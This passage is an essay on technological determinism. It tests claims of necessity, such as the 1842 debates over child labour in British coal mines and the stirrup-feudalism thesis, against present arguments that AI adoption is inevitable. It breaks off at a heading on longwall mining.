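# Technological determinism and the range of choices a technology leaves: child labour in coal mines, other historical tests, and the AI race

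## The question and the distinctions it needs

Technological determinism is the claim that technology develops by its own logic, that it fixes how a society lives and works, or both. Opponents reply that people choose, within limits, what to do with their inventions. Both sides have argued mostly from historical cases, and British coal mining is a good one.

In 1842 Parliament debated a bill to keep women and young children out of the mines, and some owners answered that certain seams could not be worked without children. Heesom's *The Northern Coal-Owners and the Opposition to the Coal Mines Act* reports that Yorkshire owners called boys between eight and fourteen essential in thin seams, because the cost of making roadways high enough for adults would make the mines unprofitable. The bill passed in a weakened form, with a minimum age of ten for boys. A further Act in 1860 raised the age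 to twelve, according to UK Parliament's history of mining law. Children eventually left the pits altogether, and Britain was still mining coal more than a century after these Acts.

Some writers now make a comparable claim about artificial intelligence. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that any nation that declines to adopt AI will quickly fall far behind the rest. Quartz took an essay by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, to mean that nobody inside the AI race can be trusted to slow it down. The coal case can help to show what sort of claim "we have no choice" is, and what evidence would count for or against it. It cannot show that people who plead necessity are always wrong, because it is only one case and the owners' claim had some merit for some of their seams.

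### Invention, adoption and use

Someone who calls a technology unstoppable may mean any of three things. The first is that somebody will invent it. The second is that a society will adopt it, so that large numbers of people or firms come to rely on it. The third is that people will use it in a particular way, which covers who works with it, on what terms and for what purpose.

The car shows how far the answers can differ. Karl Benz and Gottlieb Daimler independently built petrol-driven vehicles in Germany in the mid-1880s, and it is hard to imagine the twentieth century without one. Mass ownership was much less fixed. The United States had roughly one car for every five people by the end of the 1920s. Britain had the same engines and its own motor industry, but didn't reach that level until the late 1960s. City layout varied even more. Houston spread out along its motorways, while Amsterdam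 kept a dense centre where many people cycle, though plenty of them also own cars.

The answers also affect one another. A household in Houston needs a car far more than one in Amsterdam does, because of earlier decisions about roads and housing. What looks like a requirement of the technology may come from the way people have already arranged things around it. This was partly true of thin-seam mining. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Lord Ashley, who introduced the 1842 bill, told the Commons of Yorkshire roadways only 22 inches high. A passage of that height leaves little room for a grown man, but it was that low because nobody had paid to cut away more rock.

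Arguments about AI often treat the three questions as one. Barnett and colleagues rely heavily on multiple discovery, in which several people independently make the same invention at about the same time. For instance, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found the modern process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Such cases are evidence about invention, but the essay concludes that AI will take over whole jobs instead of assisting the people who do them, which is a claim about use. Multiple discovery doesn't support that claim. The essay's separate argument for it, which may be right, is based on competition: a thousand autonomous robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present, whereas a better vacuum cleaner still needs a person to push it.

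In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei separates the questions more clearly. He calls humanity's passage into powerful AI inevitable but sees "some room to choose a better path" in how businesses adopt it. A firm can use AI to do the same work with fewer people or more work with the same number, and he expects the market to produce both eventually.

The coal case bears directly on the question of use. By 1842 people in Britain had mined coal for centuries, and the bill's promoters did not want to end mining. Parliament was debating who should do the work. The end of child labour in the mines therefore shows that a society can keep a technology and give up one way of using it. It does not show that a society can decline a technology its rivals are taking up, still less that anyone can prevent an invention. The evidence from coal bears on those questions only indirectly. A mine owner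 who gives up cheap labour while competitors keep it faces much the same pressure as a firm or state that holds back from AI while others proceed, so whatever relieved the pressure on the owner might also relieve it on the firm or state.

The line between adopting a technology and using it depends on how one describes the technology. The Children's Employment Commission, the official inquiry behind the bill, admitted that in some mines even the youngest children had to crawl. Its conclusions, reprinted in Museum Wales' *Children in Coal Mines*, say that no outlay "compatible with a profitable return" could make those mines fit for human beings, but that such mines were few and small. If the technology is coal mining, removing children changed its use, but if it is the mining of very thin seams through crawling-height passages, a complete ban on child labour might have ended it. Both descriptions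 are accurate, so an owner could be right that a particular seam would close without children, even though the same claim about coal in general would be wrong.

### What "forces" can mean

Someone who says that a technology forces a practice on people may mean that the practice is physically necessary, that a producer needs it to survive competition, or only that it is cheaper than the alternatives.

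A made-up example shows how these differ. Suppose coal sells for 10 shillings a ton and a pit can produce it for 8 shillings with child labour. If replacing the children with adults would increase the cost to 9 shillings, child labour is merely cheaper, and an owner who gives it up earns one shilling a ton instead of two. If it would increase the cost to 11, then as long as the price stays at 10, the owner must employ children or close. If no number of adults at any wage could get the coal out, children are physically necessary.

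The price in this example depends on what other owners do. If they all use children and undercut one another until coal sells for little more than 8 shillings, the pit with costs of 9 will fail as well. Using children, which was once merely cheaper, will then be necessary for survival. If every owner has to pay adults, the price may rise far enough to keep most of them in business. The need to use children is real for the owner who faces it, but it comes from what competitors do as well as from the coal.

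People in 1842 made claims of all these kinds, and did not always say which they meant. Some claims were physical. Heesom cites witnesses from around Wakefield and Huddersfield who held that children could not easily acquire the posture for thin seams after the age of nine. David Swallow, a Yorkshire collier, replied that he could teach anyone the trade in three months. Ashley cited evidence from Ireland, where, according to Hansard, young people between thirteen and eighteen did all the underground work that small children did in Britain. This shows that coal mining as such did not physically require small children, though Irish seams may have been easier to work, so the comparison does not settle whether the most difficult British seams required them.

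The Yorkshire owners argued that the mines could not survive with higher roadways because they would become unprofitable. They never said that such roadways were impossible to build. Sir George Clerk, a colliery owner, argued in the same way about employing women. He predicted in a letter that many small collieries would close because their profits could not cover the expense of any other system. Lord Londonderry, a great coal owner and the bill's fiercest opponent in the Lords, read the letter out during the debate recorded in Hansard's *Mines and Collieries*.

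Earlier in the same debate, Londonderry had interrupted to make a stronger claim, that some seams "require the employment of women". The Earl of Devon, who had charge of the bill in the Lords, asked what peculiar seam could need grown women instead of grown men. Devon thought it was all "a question of expense" and pointed to the Duke of Buccleuch's pits, whose manager had excluded women and young children and had never needed to raise the price of coal. This is decent evidence against physical necessity but weaker evidence against Clerk, because what worked in a rich duke's pits may not have worked in small collieries that barely made a profit.

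The word "cheaper" also doesn't specify who gains. Ashley, in Hansard, quoted an underlooker (a kind of underground foreman) who reckoned that a woman of twenty would work for two shillings a day or less and a man of that age would want three and sixpence. But the underlooker thought that this made little difference to the coal master, who paid the same whoever did the work, and the collier who hired the woman kept the saving.

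### What "inevitable" can mean

"Inevitable" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that something will happen eventually, that it will happen by a given date, or that it will happen whatever anyone does, including governments, firms and voters.

Nearly all forecasts about technology are predictions of what people will choose to do, because people have to do the inventing, the buying and the hiring. They are like a forecast of a traffic jam on a busy road next Monday morning. The jam is almost as easy to predict as an eclipse, which will happen whatever anyone does, but it depends on thousands of drivers choosing to set out at the same hour, and a road charge might prevent it. A forecaster who claims that a technology will arrive whatever anyone does must also show that somebody else would step in for anyone who held back, and that the people concerned could not agree to hold back together.

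Barnett and colleagues move between these meanings. Their strongest claim is that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "regardless of what choices we make now". They then say that barriers can delay the outcome but not prevent it, which means that choices do affect the date. Later they allow that societies may manage to delay a technology or regulate its use, and deny only that societies can forgo one that offers quick and overwhelming advantages. In this last version, their claim is that such a technology will arrive eventually.

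A claim with no date is hard to test. People seem to have declined to develop human cloning, and Barnett and colleagues accept that it appears to be a genuine counterexample. They reply that cloning would take many decades to yield a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation. This is fair as far as it goes, but it leaves open how long people would have to abstain before the abstention counted as evidence.

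The timing of an inevitable change also matters a great deal to the people living before it. Suppose better machinery would have removed children from the mines by 1900 in any case. A law that removed them in 1860 would still have changed how two generations of miners' children grew up.

### Choices, substitutes and common rules

Opponents of determinism say that a technology leaves people a range of choices. Here, that range means the set of social arrangements that people can sustain with a given technology under given conditions. It excludes arrangements that would collapse after a month. The conditions include wages, prices, laws and the behaviour of competitors, so the range can widen or narrow even if the technology stays the same. Each arrangement in the range has its own disadvantages, which may outweigh its benefits.

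Trappers were children who opened and shut the ventilation doors underground. In a statement printed in Hansard's *Mines and Collieries* for June 1842, the coal owners of Durham and Northumberland said that a properly built door closed by itself, so the boy had only to pull it open with a string. They added that "maimed old men" generally kept the important doors. The owners were defending themselves against the Commission and meant to show how light the work was. Even so, their remark is evidence against the idea that the doors required children, because the northern pits already had other keepers for the most important ones.

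The old men were a substitute, meaning another way to get roughly the same benefit at a tolerable cost. The self-closing door was only a partial substitute, since somebody still had to open it. For the hurrier, the child who moved coal from the face where colliers cut it, the obvious substitute was a horse. According to the Commission's conclusions in Museum Wales, horses could go right up to the workings where the seam was thick. They could not do so where the passage was only high enough to crawl through, so whether a substitute exists may vary from one pit to the next. Barnett and colleagues give substitutes similar importance. They argue that governments found nuclear power easy to restrict because coal, oil and gas could replace it, but had difficulty restricting nuclear weapons, which had no substitute.

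When a substitute costs more, an owner may be unable to adopt it alone. A common rule binds all competitors at once, so obeying it puts none at a disadvantage. For example, the UK Parliament's *Mines and Collieries Act 1842* applied its ban on women's work underground to "any Owner of any Mine or Colliery whatsoever". Ashley also wanted a common rule across industries. The Factory Act already barred children under thirteen from full-time work, and mill owners complained that unregulated trades, including coal mining, were drawing children away. Ashley told the Commons that he was anxious to bring them all to "this one level".

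A rule that applies to everyone can burden some people far more than others. According to Hansard for 24 June 1842, R. Scott, a member of the Commons, said that the bill could not affect the northern mines and would help their owners by hindering mines elsewhere. Peter Ainsworth, the bill's leading opponent in the Commons, owned a Lancashire colliery with a thin seam. By his account, each collier there needed two small boys to carry away the coal.

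## What technological determinists claim

The strongest form of technological determinism combines two premises:

1. Technology develops by its own logic, whatever people want from it.
2. The technology a society has fixes how that society is organised.

If both claims are true, people have no say in the long run over what kind of society they live in. Barnett and colleagues come close to believing both claims about AI.

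A person can hold either premise without the other. Someone who accepts only the premise about technology might think that the petrol-driven car was bound to appear by about 1890, but that Houston and Amsterdam could each have grown the way the other did. Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, made an argument that needs only the premise about society. He thought that a country that relied on plutonium for its power might need much heavier surveillance to prevent theft, at some cost to civil liberties. Someone can accept this and still think that the country was free to choose another fuel. MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999), in *Introductory essay*, point out that the modest recycling of spent nuclear fuel had not restricted civil liberties, but they think that arguments of this form deserve attention.

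How people should respond also depends on which premise is true. If only the premise about technology is true, there is little point in resisting an invention, but it is well worth arguing about how to use it. If only the premise about society is true, people have to choose before they adopt the technology, because afterwards it will be too late.

MacKenzie and Wajcman reject the premise about technology more firmly than the one about society. They worry that people who think technology changes by itself will concentrate on adapting to it and stop trying to shape it. That is a good reason to care whether the premise is true, but their evidence against it comes from the history of engineering. In their view, the particular problems engineers work on explain what engineers build at least as well as the available science does.

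### Marx and the mills

The most famous sentence in this debate comes from Karl Marx's *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847): "The hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord; the steam-mill ..." Taken literally, it describes only how technology affects society, not why anyone built a steam-mill. It is also poor history. MacKenzie (1984), in *Marx and the Machine*, cites work by the historian Marc Bloch suggesting that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills because they could extract more in dues from peasants at central water-mills.

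Whether Marx was a determinist depends largely on how one reads a preface he published in 1859. He wrote there that people enter into relations of production (roughly, who owns what and who works for whom) that are "appropriate to a given stage" in the development of the forces of production. This implies technological determinism only if "forces of production" means technology and these forces develop independently of the relations. MacKenzie doubts both assumptions. Even William Shaw, who defended a determinist reading of Marx, conceded that the forces include workers' skill, knowledge and experience, in which case people are among the forces that drive history.

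The word "determine" is also ambiguous. MacKenzie, following the critic Raymond Williams, notes that it can mean to set limits, as when lawyers speak of the determination of a lease. In this sense, a society's technology rules out some arrangements but leaves open which of the others the society adopts.

Marx's longest discussion of machinery, in the first volume of *Capital*, also fits badly with strict determinism. He wrote that one could compile a whole history of inventions made since 1830 to give employers weapons against workers' revolts. If he was right, conflict between employers and workers affected which machines existed, so technology did not develop purely by its own logic.

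Scholars still disagree about how deterministic Marx was. Stillman, in *Marx Myths and Legends*, calls economic determinism in Marx a myth, but reports that readers have used the 1859 preface to support everything from soft to hard determinism. The sentence about the mills is much more deterministic than most of what Marx wrote about machines, and he may never have meant it as a theory. MacKenzie describes it as an aside in a discussion of economic concepts.

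### Veblen, Ogburn and Ellul

Thorstein Veblen, an American economist, suggested that machines might change a society by changing how the people who work with them think. "The machine throws out anthropomorphic habits of thought," he wrote in 1904. A weaver learns that a power loom stops because a thread has snapped, and that neither prayer nor social rank will restart it. Veblen thought that years of such work would teach people to think in terms of physical cause and effect and weaken their attachment to custom, religion and even property rights. This is a plausible account of habits at work, but his prediction about their wider effects was poor. The United States was the world's leading industrial country for most of the twentieth century and remained far more religious than most other rich countries.

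The sociologist William Ogburn argued in *Social Change* (1922) that tools and machines usually change first, and that laws and customs adjust after a delay, which he called cultural lag. Industrial accidents were one of his examples. Factory machinery injured many American workers in the late nineteenth century, but most states did not pass laws to compensate them until the 1910s.

The word "lag" implies that every society is heading for the same adjustment and that some are just late. This is partly true, since nearly all industrial countries eventually compensated injured workers. But Germany had compulsory accident insurance from 1884, about a generation before most American states had anything similar. The machinery may have created the problem, but it didn't determine how long workers waited for compensation.

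Ogburn also held a version of the premise about technology. In a 1922 article, he and Dorothy Thomas argued that an invention must come once its components exist, asking, "Given the boat and the steam engine, is not the steamboat inevitable?" Their main evidence was multiple discovery, in which several people independently make the same discovery or invention. MacKenzie and Wajcman reply that inventions which look the same often turn out to differ in important ways. For example, steamboats can be driven by paddle wheels or by a propeller, so the steamboat might have been inevitable even if neither design was.

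Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and theologian, went furthest. In *The Technological Society* (1954), he used "technique" to mean any method that people have worked out rationally for the sake of efficiency, including methods of management and propaganda as well as machines. Ellul argued that technique had become autonomous, because when two methods compete, people compare the results and take the more efficient one, so nobody really chooses. According to UMSL's *Alternatives to Technological Determinism*, a set of university lecture notes, Ellul thought that people cannot even reject a technique without applying another. For example, a firm that gives up on one management system usually brings in a consultant with a new one.

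But a method can be efficient only relative to a goal. The low coal roadways of Yorkshire were efficient because they saved on cutting rock, but they were terrible for the children who worked in them. Ellul could answer that modern societies no longer give much weight to goals like children's health. If so, the problem is what people value, and people sometimes change their minds about that. Ellul seems to have allowed for this. According to UMSL's *Technological Determinism*, he thought technology was not necessarily unstoppable but had come to look that way because people had abdicated responsibility for it.

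### Heilbroner's fixed sequence

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) asked what evidence supported Marx's sentence about the mills. He began with the order of inventions. He believed that technology follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance", so a society cannot reach the steam-mill before the hand-mill, the hydroelectric plant before the steam-mill, or nuclear power before electricity.

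Heilbroner gave three pieces of evidence. The first was multiple discovery. The second was that technology rarely leaps ahead, so nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700. The third was that scientists can often predict in general terms what will be possible in twenty-five or even fifty years. He admitted that this evidence was not proof.

He also explained why such an order might exist. Inventors cannot get far beyond what people know or can make. Hero of Alexandria described a steam engine in antiquity, but it was only a toy. Even in the eighteenth century, James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to fit a piston to its cylinder. A steam industry needed metalworkers who could cast large iron cylinders accurately, as well as many other specialised trades, which could develop only as people accumulated capital.

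This explanation is convincing, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Heilbroner drew. Hand-mills may have been necessary for steam-mills without making them inevitable, just as a house needs a ground floor before a first floor, but its owner can stop at the ground floor or add a wing instead. Latecomers can also skip steps. Many people in Africa acquired a mobile phone without ever having had a landline, which was possible because other countries had already developed the technology. This example is a problem for the idea that each society must go through every stage, but not for the idea that the world as a whole follows a rough order.

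Heilbroner was more cautious about the premise about society. He thought a technology imposes a certain kind of workforce and supervision. A late medieval craftsman could work at home, at hours that varied with the season, whereas a steam-mill needed people in the factory whenever the engine was running. But he doubted that the mill needed a capitalist, since the Soviet Union used much the same machinery as capitalist countries and called itself socialist. He thought Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager.

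Even claims about a technology's effect on the workforce can be wrong. Heilbroner quotes the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who complained that engineers credited the typewriter with bringing women into offices. Japan also had women office workers, with practically no help from typewriters.

Heilbroner also acknowledged that society shapes technology. Some societies put far more effort into invention than others, and the rewards they offer influence what inventors work on. Manufacturing with interchangeable parts appeared first in France and then independently in England, but it did not last in either country because neither governments nor customers were interested. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. Where labour is cheap and plentiful, employers have little reason to buy machines that save it.

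Heilbroner recommended "soft determinism", a phrase he took from the philosopher William James. Soft determinism is the claim that a technology makes some social outcomes much more likely or much easier to bring about, without making any one of them inevitable. Hard determinism is the claim that a technology allows only one social outcome in the long run.

At the end of the essay, Heilbroner suggested that technological determinism was a problem of a particular period, in which markets spread new techniques through the economy and governments had only rudimentary means of controlling them. Technical change felt like an outside force to people living through it. If he is right, the force of technology depends partly on social arrangements, and stronger public control could reduce it.

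### Bimber's three accounts and Dafoe's wider family

The political scientist Bruce Bimber thought that writers were using one name for three quite different ideas.

The norm-based account, which Bimber also called normative, is that people come to treat efficiency and output as their highest goals and judge everything else by them. Ellul argued roughly this. The unintended-consequences account is that technologies have effects that nobody plans or controls. For instance, few people who bought cars in the 1920s meant to cause traffic jams or put village shops out of business. The nomological account, from the Greek word for law, is that the state of technology and the laws of nature together allow only one future for society.

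The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?*, a review of a 1994 collection of essays on determinism, explains that Bimber defined both "technological" and "determinism" strictly and found that only the nomological account satisfied both definitions. The norm-based account fails because the driving force is a set of values that people hold and could give up, not technology. The unintended-consequences account fails because an outcome can be unplanned without being the only possible one. Unintended consequences are also not specific to technology, since wars and tax laws have them too.

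The nomological account is essentially hard determinism, and Bimber considered it implausible as a theory of history. He therefore recommended that people stop using the language of determinism when discussing technology's social effects. The review treats Heilbroner's essay as representative of the nomological account. This fits his claim that inventions follow a fixed sequence, but it hardly fits his view of society, which he was careful to call soft determinism.

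Bimber's definitions are clear, but almost nobody's views meet them. Someone who accepts them can easily dismiss determinism without answering the more modest claims that Heilbroner and others made.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe took the opposite approach in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Dafoe observed that "technological determinism" is mostly a critic's term, which people use to dismiss claims they dislike. He proposed applying it to a whole family of claims that put more emphasis than usual on technology's independence and its power to shape society. This brings in several claims that are weaker than the nomological one:

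- **Unplanned effects.** Winner spoke of technological drift, in which people control individual inventions but merely adapt to the accumulated results.
- **Effects built into a design.** Winner also claimed that Robert Moses, who built much of New York's road system, designed it to help some kinds of people travel and to hinder others. Moses had a choice, but later residents had to live with his roads.
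- **Resistance to change.** A large technical system may become very hard to alter once people have built it.
- **Long-run direction.** Technology may move in a definite direction over centuries, even if people could have made different decisions in any given year.

Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others. The roads of New York, for example, have no bearing on whether technology has a direction over centuries.

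Dafoe also argued that determinists and their opponents may both be right, at different scales. A historian who studies one factory for one year is likely to find managers and workers arguing about every new machine, with the result in doubt, while one who studies Europe over two centuries will see machines replacing hand labour in one trade after another. According to The Frailest Thing, the historian Thomas Misa similarly observed that close study tends to undermine large determinist claims but also misses the large trends. Misa recommended studying institutions at an intermediate scale, such as those between a single firm and the whole market.

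A trend visible only at a large scale still needs an explanation, since it consists of many local decisions. Dafoe's explanation is that military and economic competition eliminates the societies and firms whose decisions go against the trend.

### Technological momentum

Thomas Hughes, an American historian of technology, thought that how much people can shape a technological system depends on its age. When a system is new, people can shape it fairly easily. As it grows, companies invest in it, workers train for it and governments write laws around it, until changing it becomes slow and expensive. Hughes called this technological momentum. In The Frailest Thing's summary of his view, social explanations work best for young systems and determinist explanations for mature ones.

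One of Hughes's main examples was the German chemical industry. Shortly before the First World War, BASF learned to make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen at high pressure, and during the war it built enormous plants to supply explosives. After the war it had expensive equipment and a large staff expert in high-pressure chemistry, so it looked for other uses for them. It made methanol and then, as part of the larger firm IG Farben, petrol from coal. By the early 1930s oil was so cheap that the petrol could not compete. In December 1933 the firm signed an agreement in which the new Nazi government guaranteed a price for the petrol.

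The firm kept making petrol from coal in Germany because it had already put so much money and expertise into the process, and because it found a government that wanted the petrol for its own reasons. Nothing in chemistry required it. Momentum of this kind is a form of soft determinism that moves closer to hard determinism over time. It is compatible with the premise about society, at least for old systems, but not with the idea that technology develops by its own logic from the start.

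If Hughes is right, the best time to influence a technology is early, but that is also when people know least about what it will do. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described this dilemma in 1980. He argued that nobody can foresee the need for change while change is easy, and that change has become difficult by the time the need is obvious.

Momentum makes an old industry hard to change, but people sometimes change one anyway. Parliament changed coal mining in 1842, and the owners who complained most were often those who had already cut low roadways, as Hughes's theory would predict.

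### The stirrup and feudalism

The American historian Lynn White Jr. provided the best-known test of the premise about society. In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), he argued that the stirrup brought about feudalism, the system in which a lord granted land to vassals, his followers, in return for loyalty and military service.

Hemming sets out the argument in *The Great Stirrup Controversy*. A rider without stirrups who strikes a hard blow may fall off his horse. Stirrups brace him, so he can hold a lance firmly and hit the enemy with the weight of the horse behind it. White believed that Charles Martel, who ruled the Franks in what is now France and western Germany, realised this in the 730s and began to rely on cavalry instead of infantry. Warhorses and armour were expensive, and fighting on horseback took years of training, so Charles gave his warriors land to support them.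 Feudalism grew out of these grants.

Historians before White had suggested that Charles reorganised his army to fight Muslim invaders. According to an essay from MIT OpenCourseWare (2016), White doubted that this threat was enough to justify such an upheaval, which also put the Church's support at risk. He thought the stirrup was the missing cause. His argument does not depend on the premise about technology, since the stirrup came to Europe from Asia and the Franks did not have to invent it.

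Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton attacked the book in a 1963 review, *Technical Determinism*. Sawyer wrote the part on the stirrup, and Hilton the part on White's claims about the plough. The review's central objection was that the stirrup "made new methods possible, not inevitable", so the stirrup alone could not explain why the Franks changed their society. Other societies had the stirrup without changing as the Franks did. MacKenzie and Wajcman note that it had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest. China had stirrups centuries before the Franks, and in Charles Martel's time its emperors ruled through a large bureaucracy.

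White replied that the Anglo-Saxons had the stirrup without understanding what it made possible, and that they lost to the Normans at Hastings in 1066 because they fought on foot. The reply has some force, because a people might be free to ignore a technology and then lose their independence to a people who use it, and that freedom would mean little. But Hastings is weak evidence for this. According to Hemming, the Bayeux Tapestry, which dates from about 1080, seems to show Norman horsemen still throwing their lances or stabbing overhand much of the time, so even the Normans had not fully adopted the style of fighting that was supposed to have transformed Europe three centuries earlier.

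White did not consistently defend hard determinism. He wrote in the same book that a new device "merely opens a door, it does not compel one to enter". A softer version of his claim would be that the stirrup made feudalism much more likely under the right conditions. MacKenzie and Wajcman mention some of these conditions, including a decline in trade that left land as the only reliable source of wealth, and a ruler able to seize and redistribute land.

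Adding conditions makes the claim more believable but gives the stirrup a smaller role. A ruler with plenty of land and little money might well have paid his soldiers in land with or without stirrups. The military historian Stephen Morillo has argued that cavalry tends to dominate where central government is too weak to train good infantry. On that view, a political change explains the rise of the knight, and the stirrup at most helped.

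The softer version also requires that the stirrup arrived in time and made a large difference in battle, and the evidence is against both. Hemming judges that articles published in 1970 by Bernard Bachrach and D. A. Bullough largely demolished White's case. Matthew Bennett later argued from medieval pictures that stirrups came into use in the West at least a century after the supposed revolution. Peter Connolly reconstructed a Roman saddle with four horns that held the rider in place, and Ann Hyland, a historian and experienced rider, tested one on her own horse. Their work showed that a horseman could thrust with a heavy lance without stirrups.

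In 2016 Alan Williams, David Edge and Tobias Capwell measured lance blows and found that stirrups increased their force by less than 30 per cent, while the improved saddles and lance rests of the fifteenth century doubled the energy that reached the target. A small advantage can sometimes have large effects, but if harder blows had created feudalism, one would expect the lance rest to have caused an even greater upheaval, and no such upheaval followed.

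## What it means for a technology to leave a range of choices

Opponents of determinism can be as vague as determinists. "People have a choice" is true of nearly every situation, and no historical evidence could refute it. Testing the claim requires specifying which arrangements people could have kept going, with what technology and under what conditions.

Let R(T, C) be the range of choices that a technology T leaves under conditions C, such as prices and laws. This notation is not standard, and the writers discussed below do not use it.

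A technology leaves a choice, then, if R(T, C) has at least two members. A hard determinist holds that the set has only one member in the long run, and that this member is the same whatever C is. A soft determinist can accept several members, as long as one is much more likely than the rest.

The words "whatever C is" matter because a change in C can change which choice is in the set. In the made-up pit whose coal sells for 10 shillings a ton but would cost 11 to produce with adult labour, the set contains only child labour. If Parliament then bans child labour in every pit and the price rises to 12, the set contains only adult labour. The technology therefore did not determine whether the pit used child labour, even though the set had only one member each time.

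On this definition, the claim that people have a choice could turn out to be false. If people tried many alternatives with some technology, under varied laws and prices, and every one collapsed or drifted into the same arrangement, the determinist would be right about that technology. If two groups used the same technology under similar conditions and organised themselves differently for years, that would be evidence of a choice. How many years is a matter of judgement. An experiment that survives for six months on a grant shouldn't count, while one that pays its way for twenty years clearly should.

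### The bicycle

Social construction of technology is the view that social groups shape what a technology becomes and which version of it wins. *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) illustrates this view with the history of the bicycle.

The usual bicycle of the 1870s was the high-wheeler, or penny-farthing, whose pedals turned a huge front wheel directly. Each turn of the pedals carried the rider forward by the wheel's circumference, so a larger wheel made the bicycle faster. Its riders were mostly young men with money and nerve, who wanted it for sport. Women and older men saw it mainly as dangerous, because a rider who hit a large stone was likely to go over the handlebars.

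Pinch and Bijker use the term "interpretative flexibility" to mean that different groups see different things in the same object. It matters to their argument because different views of the bicycle led to different machines. Makers who catered for sportsmen kept enlarging the front wheel, and the Rudge Ordinary of 1892 had one 56 inches across. Others lowered the front wheel and moved the saddle back. Their experiments led to Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879, which had a chain-driven rear wheel, and eventually to the safety bicycle.

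Dunlop and the air tyre's other promoters meant it to reduce vibration, which bothered people on low-wheeled bicycles. Sporting cyclists on high-wheelers did not think vibration was a problem. Many engineers expected the tyre to slip on muddy roads, and members of the public laughed at how it looked. But when somebody fitted air tyres to a racing bicycle, it outpaced all its rivals, and soon no serious racer rode anything else. Pinch and Bijker call this closure by redefinition. The argument ended because people began to treat the tyre as the solution to a different problem, how to go fast. By 1898 people took it for granted that a safety bicycle had low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres.

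A determinist could tell the same story differently. Air tyres were faster, and a chain drive lets a small wheel cover as much ground per turn of the pedals as a large one. Once both existed, the safety bicycle was quicker as well as safer, so both sportsmen and nervous riders had a reason to buy it. Riders all over the world adopted it, and most bicycles still have roughly that shape. On this account, the social groups affected how long the process took (nineteen years by Pinch and Bijker's dating) but not its outcome.

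Pinch and Bijker answer that nothing made speed on a racetrack the natural test of a bicycle. Later events partly support them. In 1933 Francis Faure used a recumbent, a bicycle that the rider pedals lying back, to break the record for the distance ridden in an hour. The following year the sport's governing body barred recumbents from ordinary races. With a different rule, more people might ride them now. But ordinary cyclists were free to buy recumbents, and very few did, so the upright bicycle probably had real advantages too. The case is good evidence that several designs were possible in 1880, but much weaker evidence that several could have dominated by 1930.

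Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, also argue that the theory treats social groups as if they were equally powerful and all took part in the design. Bijker's later work describes which groups got their way but does not explain why. He also recommended finding the relevant groups by asking a few participants to name others, a method likely to miss anyone the participants had shut out. A technology can leave a society several options even when most of its members have no say in which is chosen. Hurriers in the Yorkshire pits, for instance, had an obvious interest in the height of the roadways but no say in how much rock the owner cut away.

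### Who steers a technology

"Social shaping" is a looser label for the idea that markets, governments and social customs influence which technologies people develop, without requiring that everything depend on how groups interpret an object. A common example comes from Ruth Schwartz Cowan, a historian of household technology. In the late 1920s Americans could buy a gas refrigerator that had no motor, so it was silent and had little to go wrong. Cowan argued that electric refrigerators won largely because General Electric and a few other big companies spent far more on developing and advertising them. Gas refrigerators still work well in caravans, so they were hardly a technical failure. But they use more energy than electric ones, and households might have rejected them anyway.

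In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson apply a similar argument to the overall direction of technology. They reject the idea that better machines automatically raise wages. An employer has a reason to hire more people and pay them more only if the technology increases the marginal product of labour, which is the output one additional worker would add. Average output per worker can rise while the marginal product falls.

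Suppose ten people in a workshop make 100 chairs a day, and an eleventh would add eight more. The owner buys a machine that lets two people make the same 100 chairs. Average output per worker has risen from 10 chairs a day to 50, but a third worker would have almost nothing to do and might add only one chair, so the owner has no reason to bid up wages. A technology that created new tasks, such as designing chairs to order, would have a better chance of raising wages.

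Acemoglu and Johnson argue that the kind of technology firms develop depends on who has power and what those people want from it. By their account, real wages in Britain hardly grew in the first decades of industrialisation, then rose steadily later in the nineteenth century, when workers were gaining unions and the vote. But the machines were changing as well. Railways created many new kinds of work and might have raised wages even if workers had remained powerless.

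The cotton gin, another of their cases, is a clearer test of what a technology requires. The gin, which separated cotton fibre from seed, was invented in 1793, and planters in the American South then expanded slavery enormously. But Southerners kept using gins after slavery was abolished in 1865, and by 1880 they were growing more cotton than before the Civil War, largely with sharecroppers and small farmers. Ginning cotton therefore did not require slaves, though the alternative was still a bad one for many of these people, who were poor and deeply in debt.

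Acemoglu and Johnson want firms to develop AI that makes workers more useful instead of replacing them. Barnett and colleagues would answer that competition will reward the firms that replace them. The answer depends on whether the first kind of AI could be profitable enough to compete with the second, and a history of wages can't establish that.

### What a technology requires and what it merely allows

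In his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner distinguished technologies that require a particular form of authority from those that are only compatible with it. His clearest example of the first kind was the atomic bomb, which is so destructive that any state that has one needs a strict chain of command to control it. Solar power is compatible with local control but does not require it. A family can own the panels on its roof, and a company can own a solar farm that covers several square miles.

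In the notation above, a technology requires a form of authority if every member of R(T, C) includes it, and is compatible with it if at least one member does. Saying that a technology requires a form of authority is therefore a weaker claim than hard determinism. The United States and the Soviet Union both kept their bombs under tight central control, but their societies had little else in common. Winner also asked whether authority that is necessary inside a technical system will spread to the society around it. France has had the bomb since 1960 and still holds competitive elections, so such authority at least does not spread automatically.

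Winner discussed a claim by Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, that a cotton mill would need strict authority under any social system because everyone had to keep time with the machinery. People usually infer such claims from the way everyone already runs the machines, which doesn't show whether the hierarchy is necessary. To find out, somebody has to try running the machines without it, as British coal miners did after the Second World War.

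### Two ways of working a longwall

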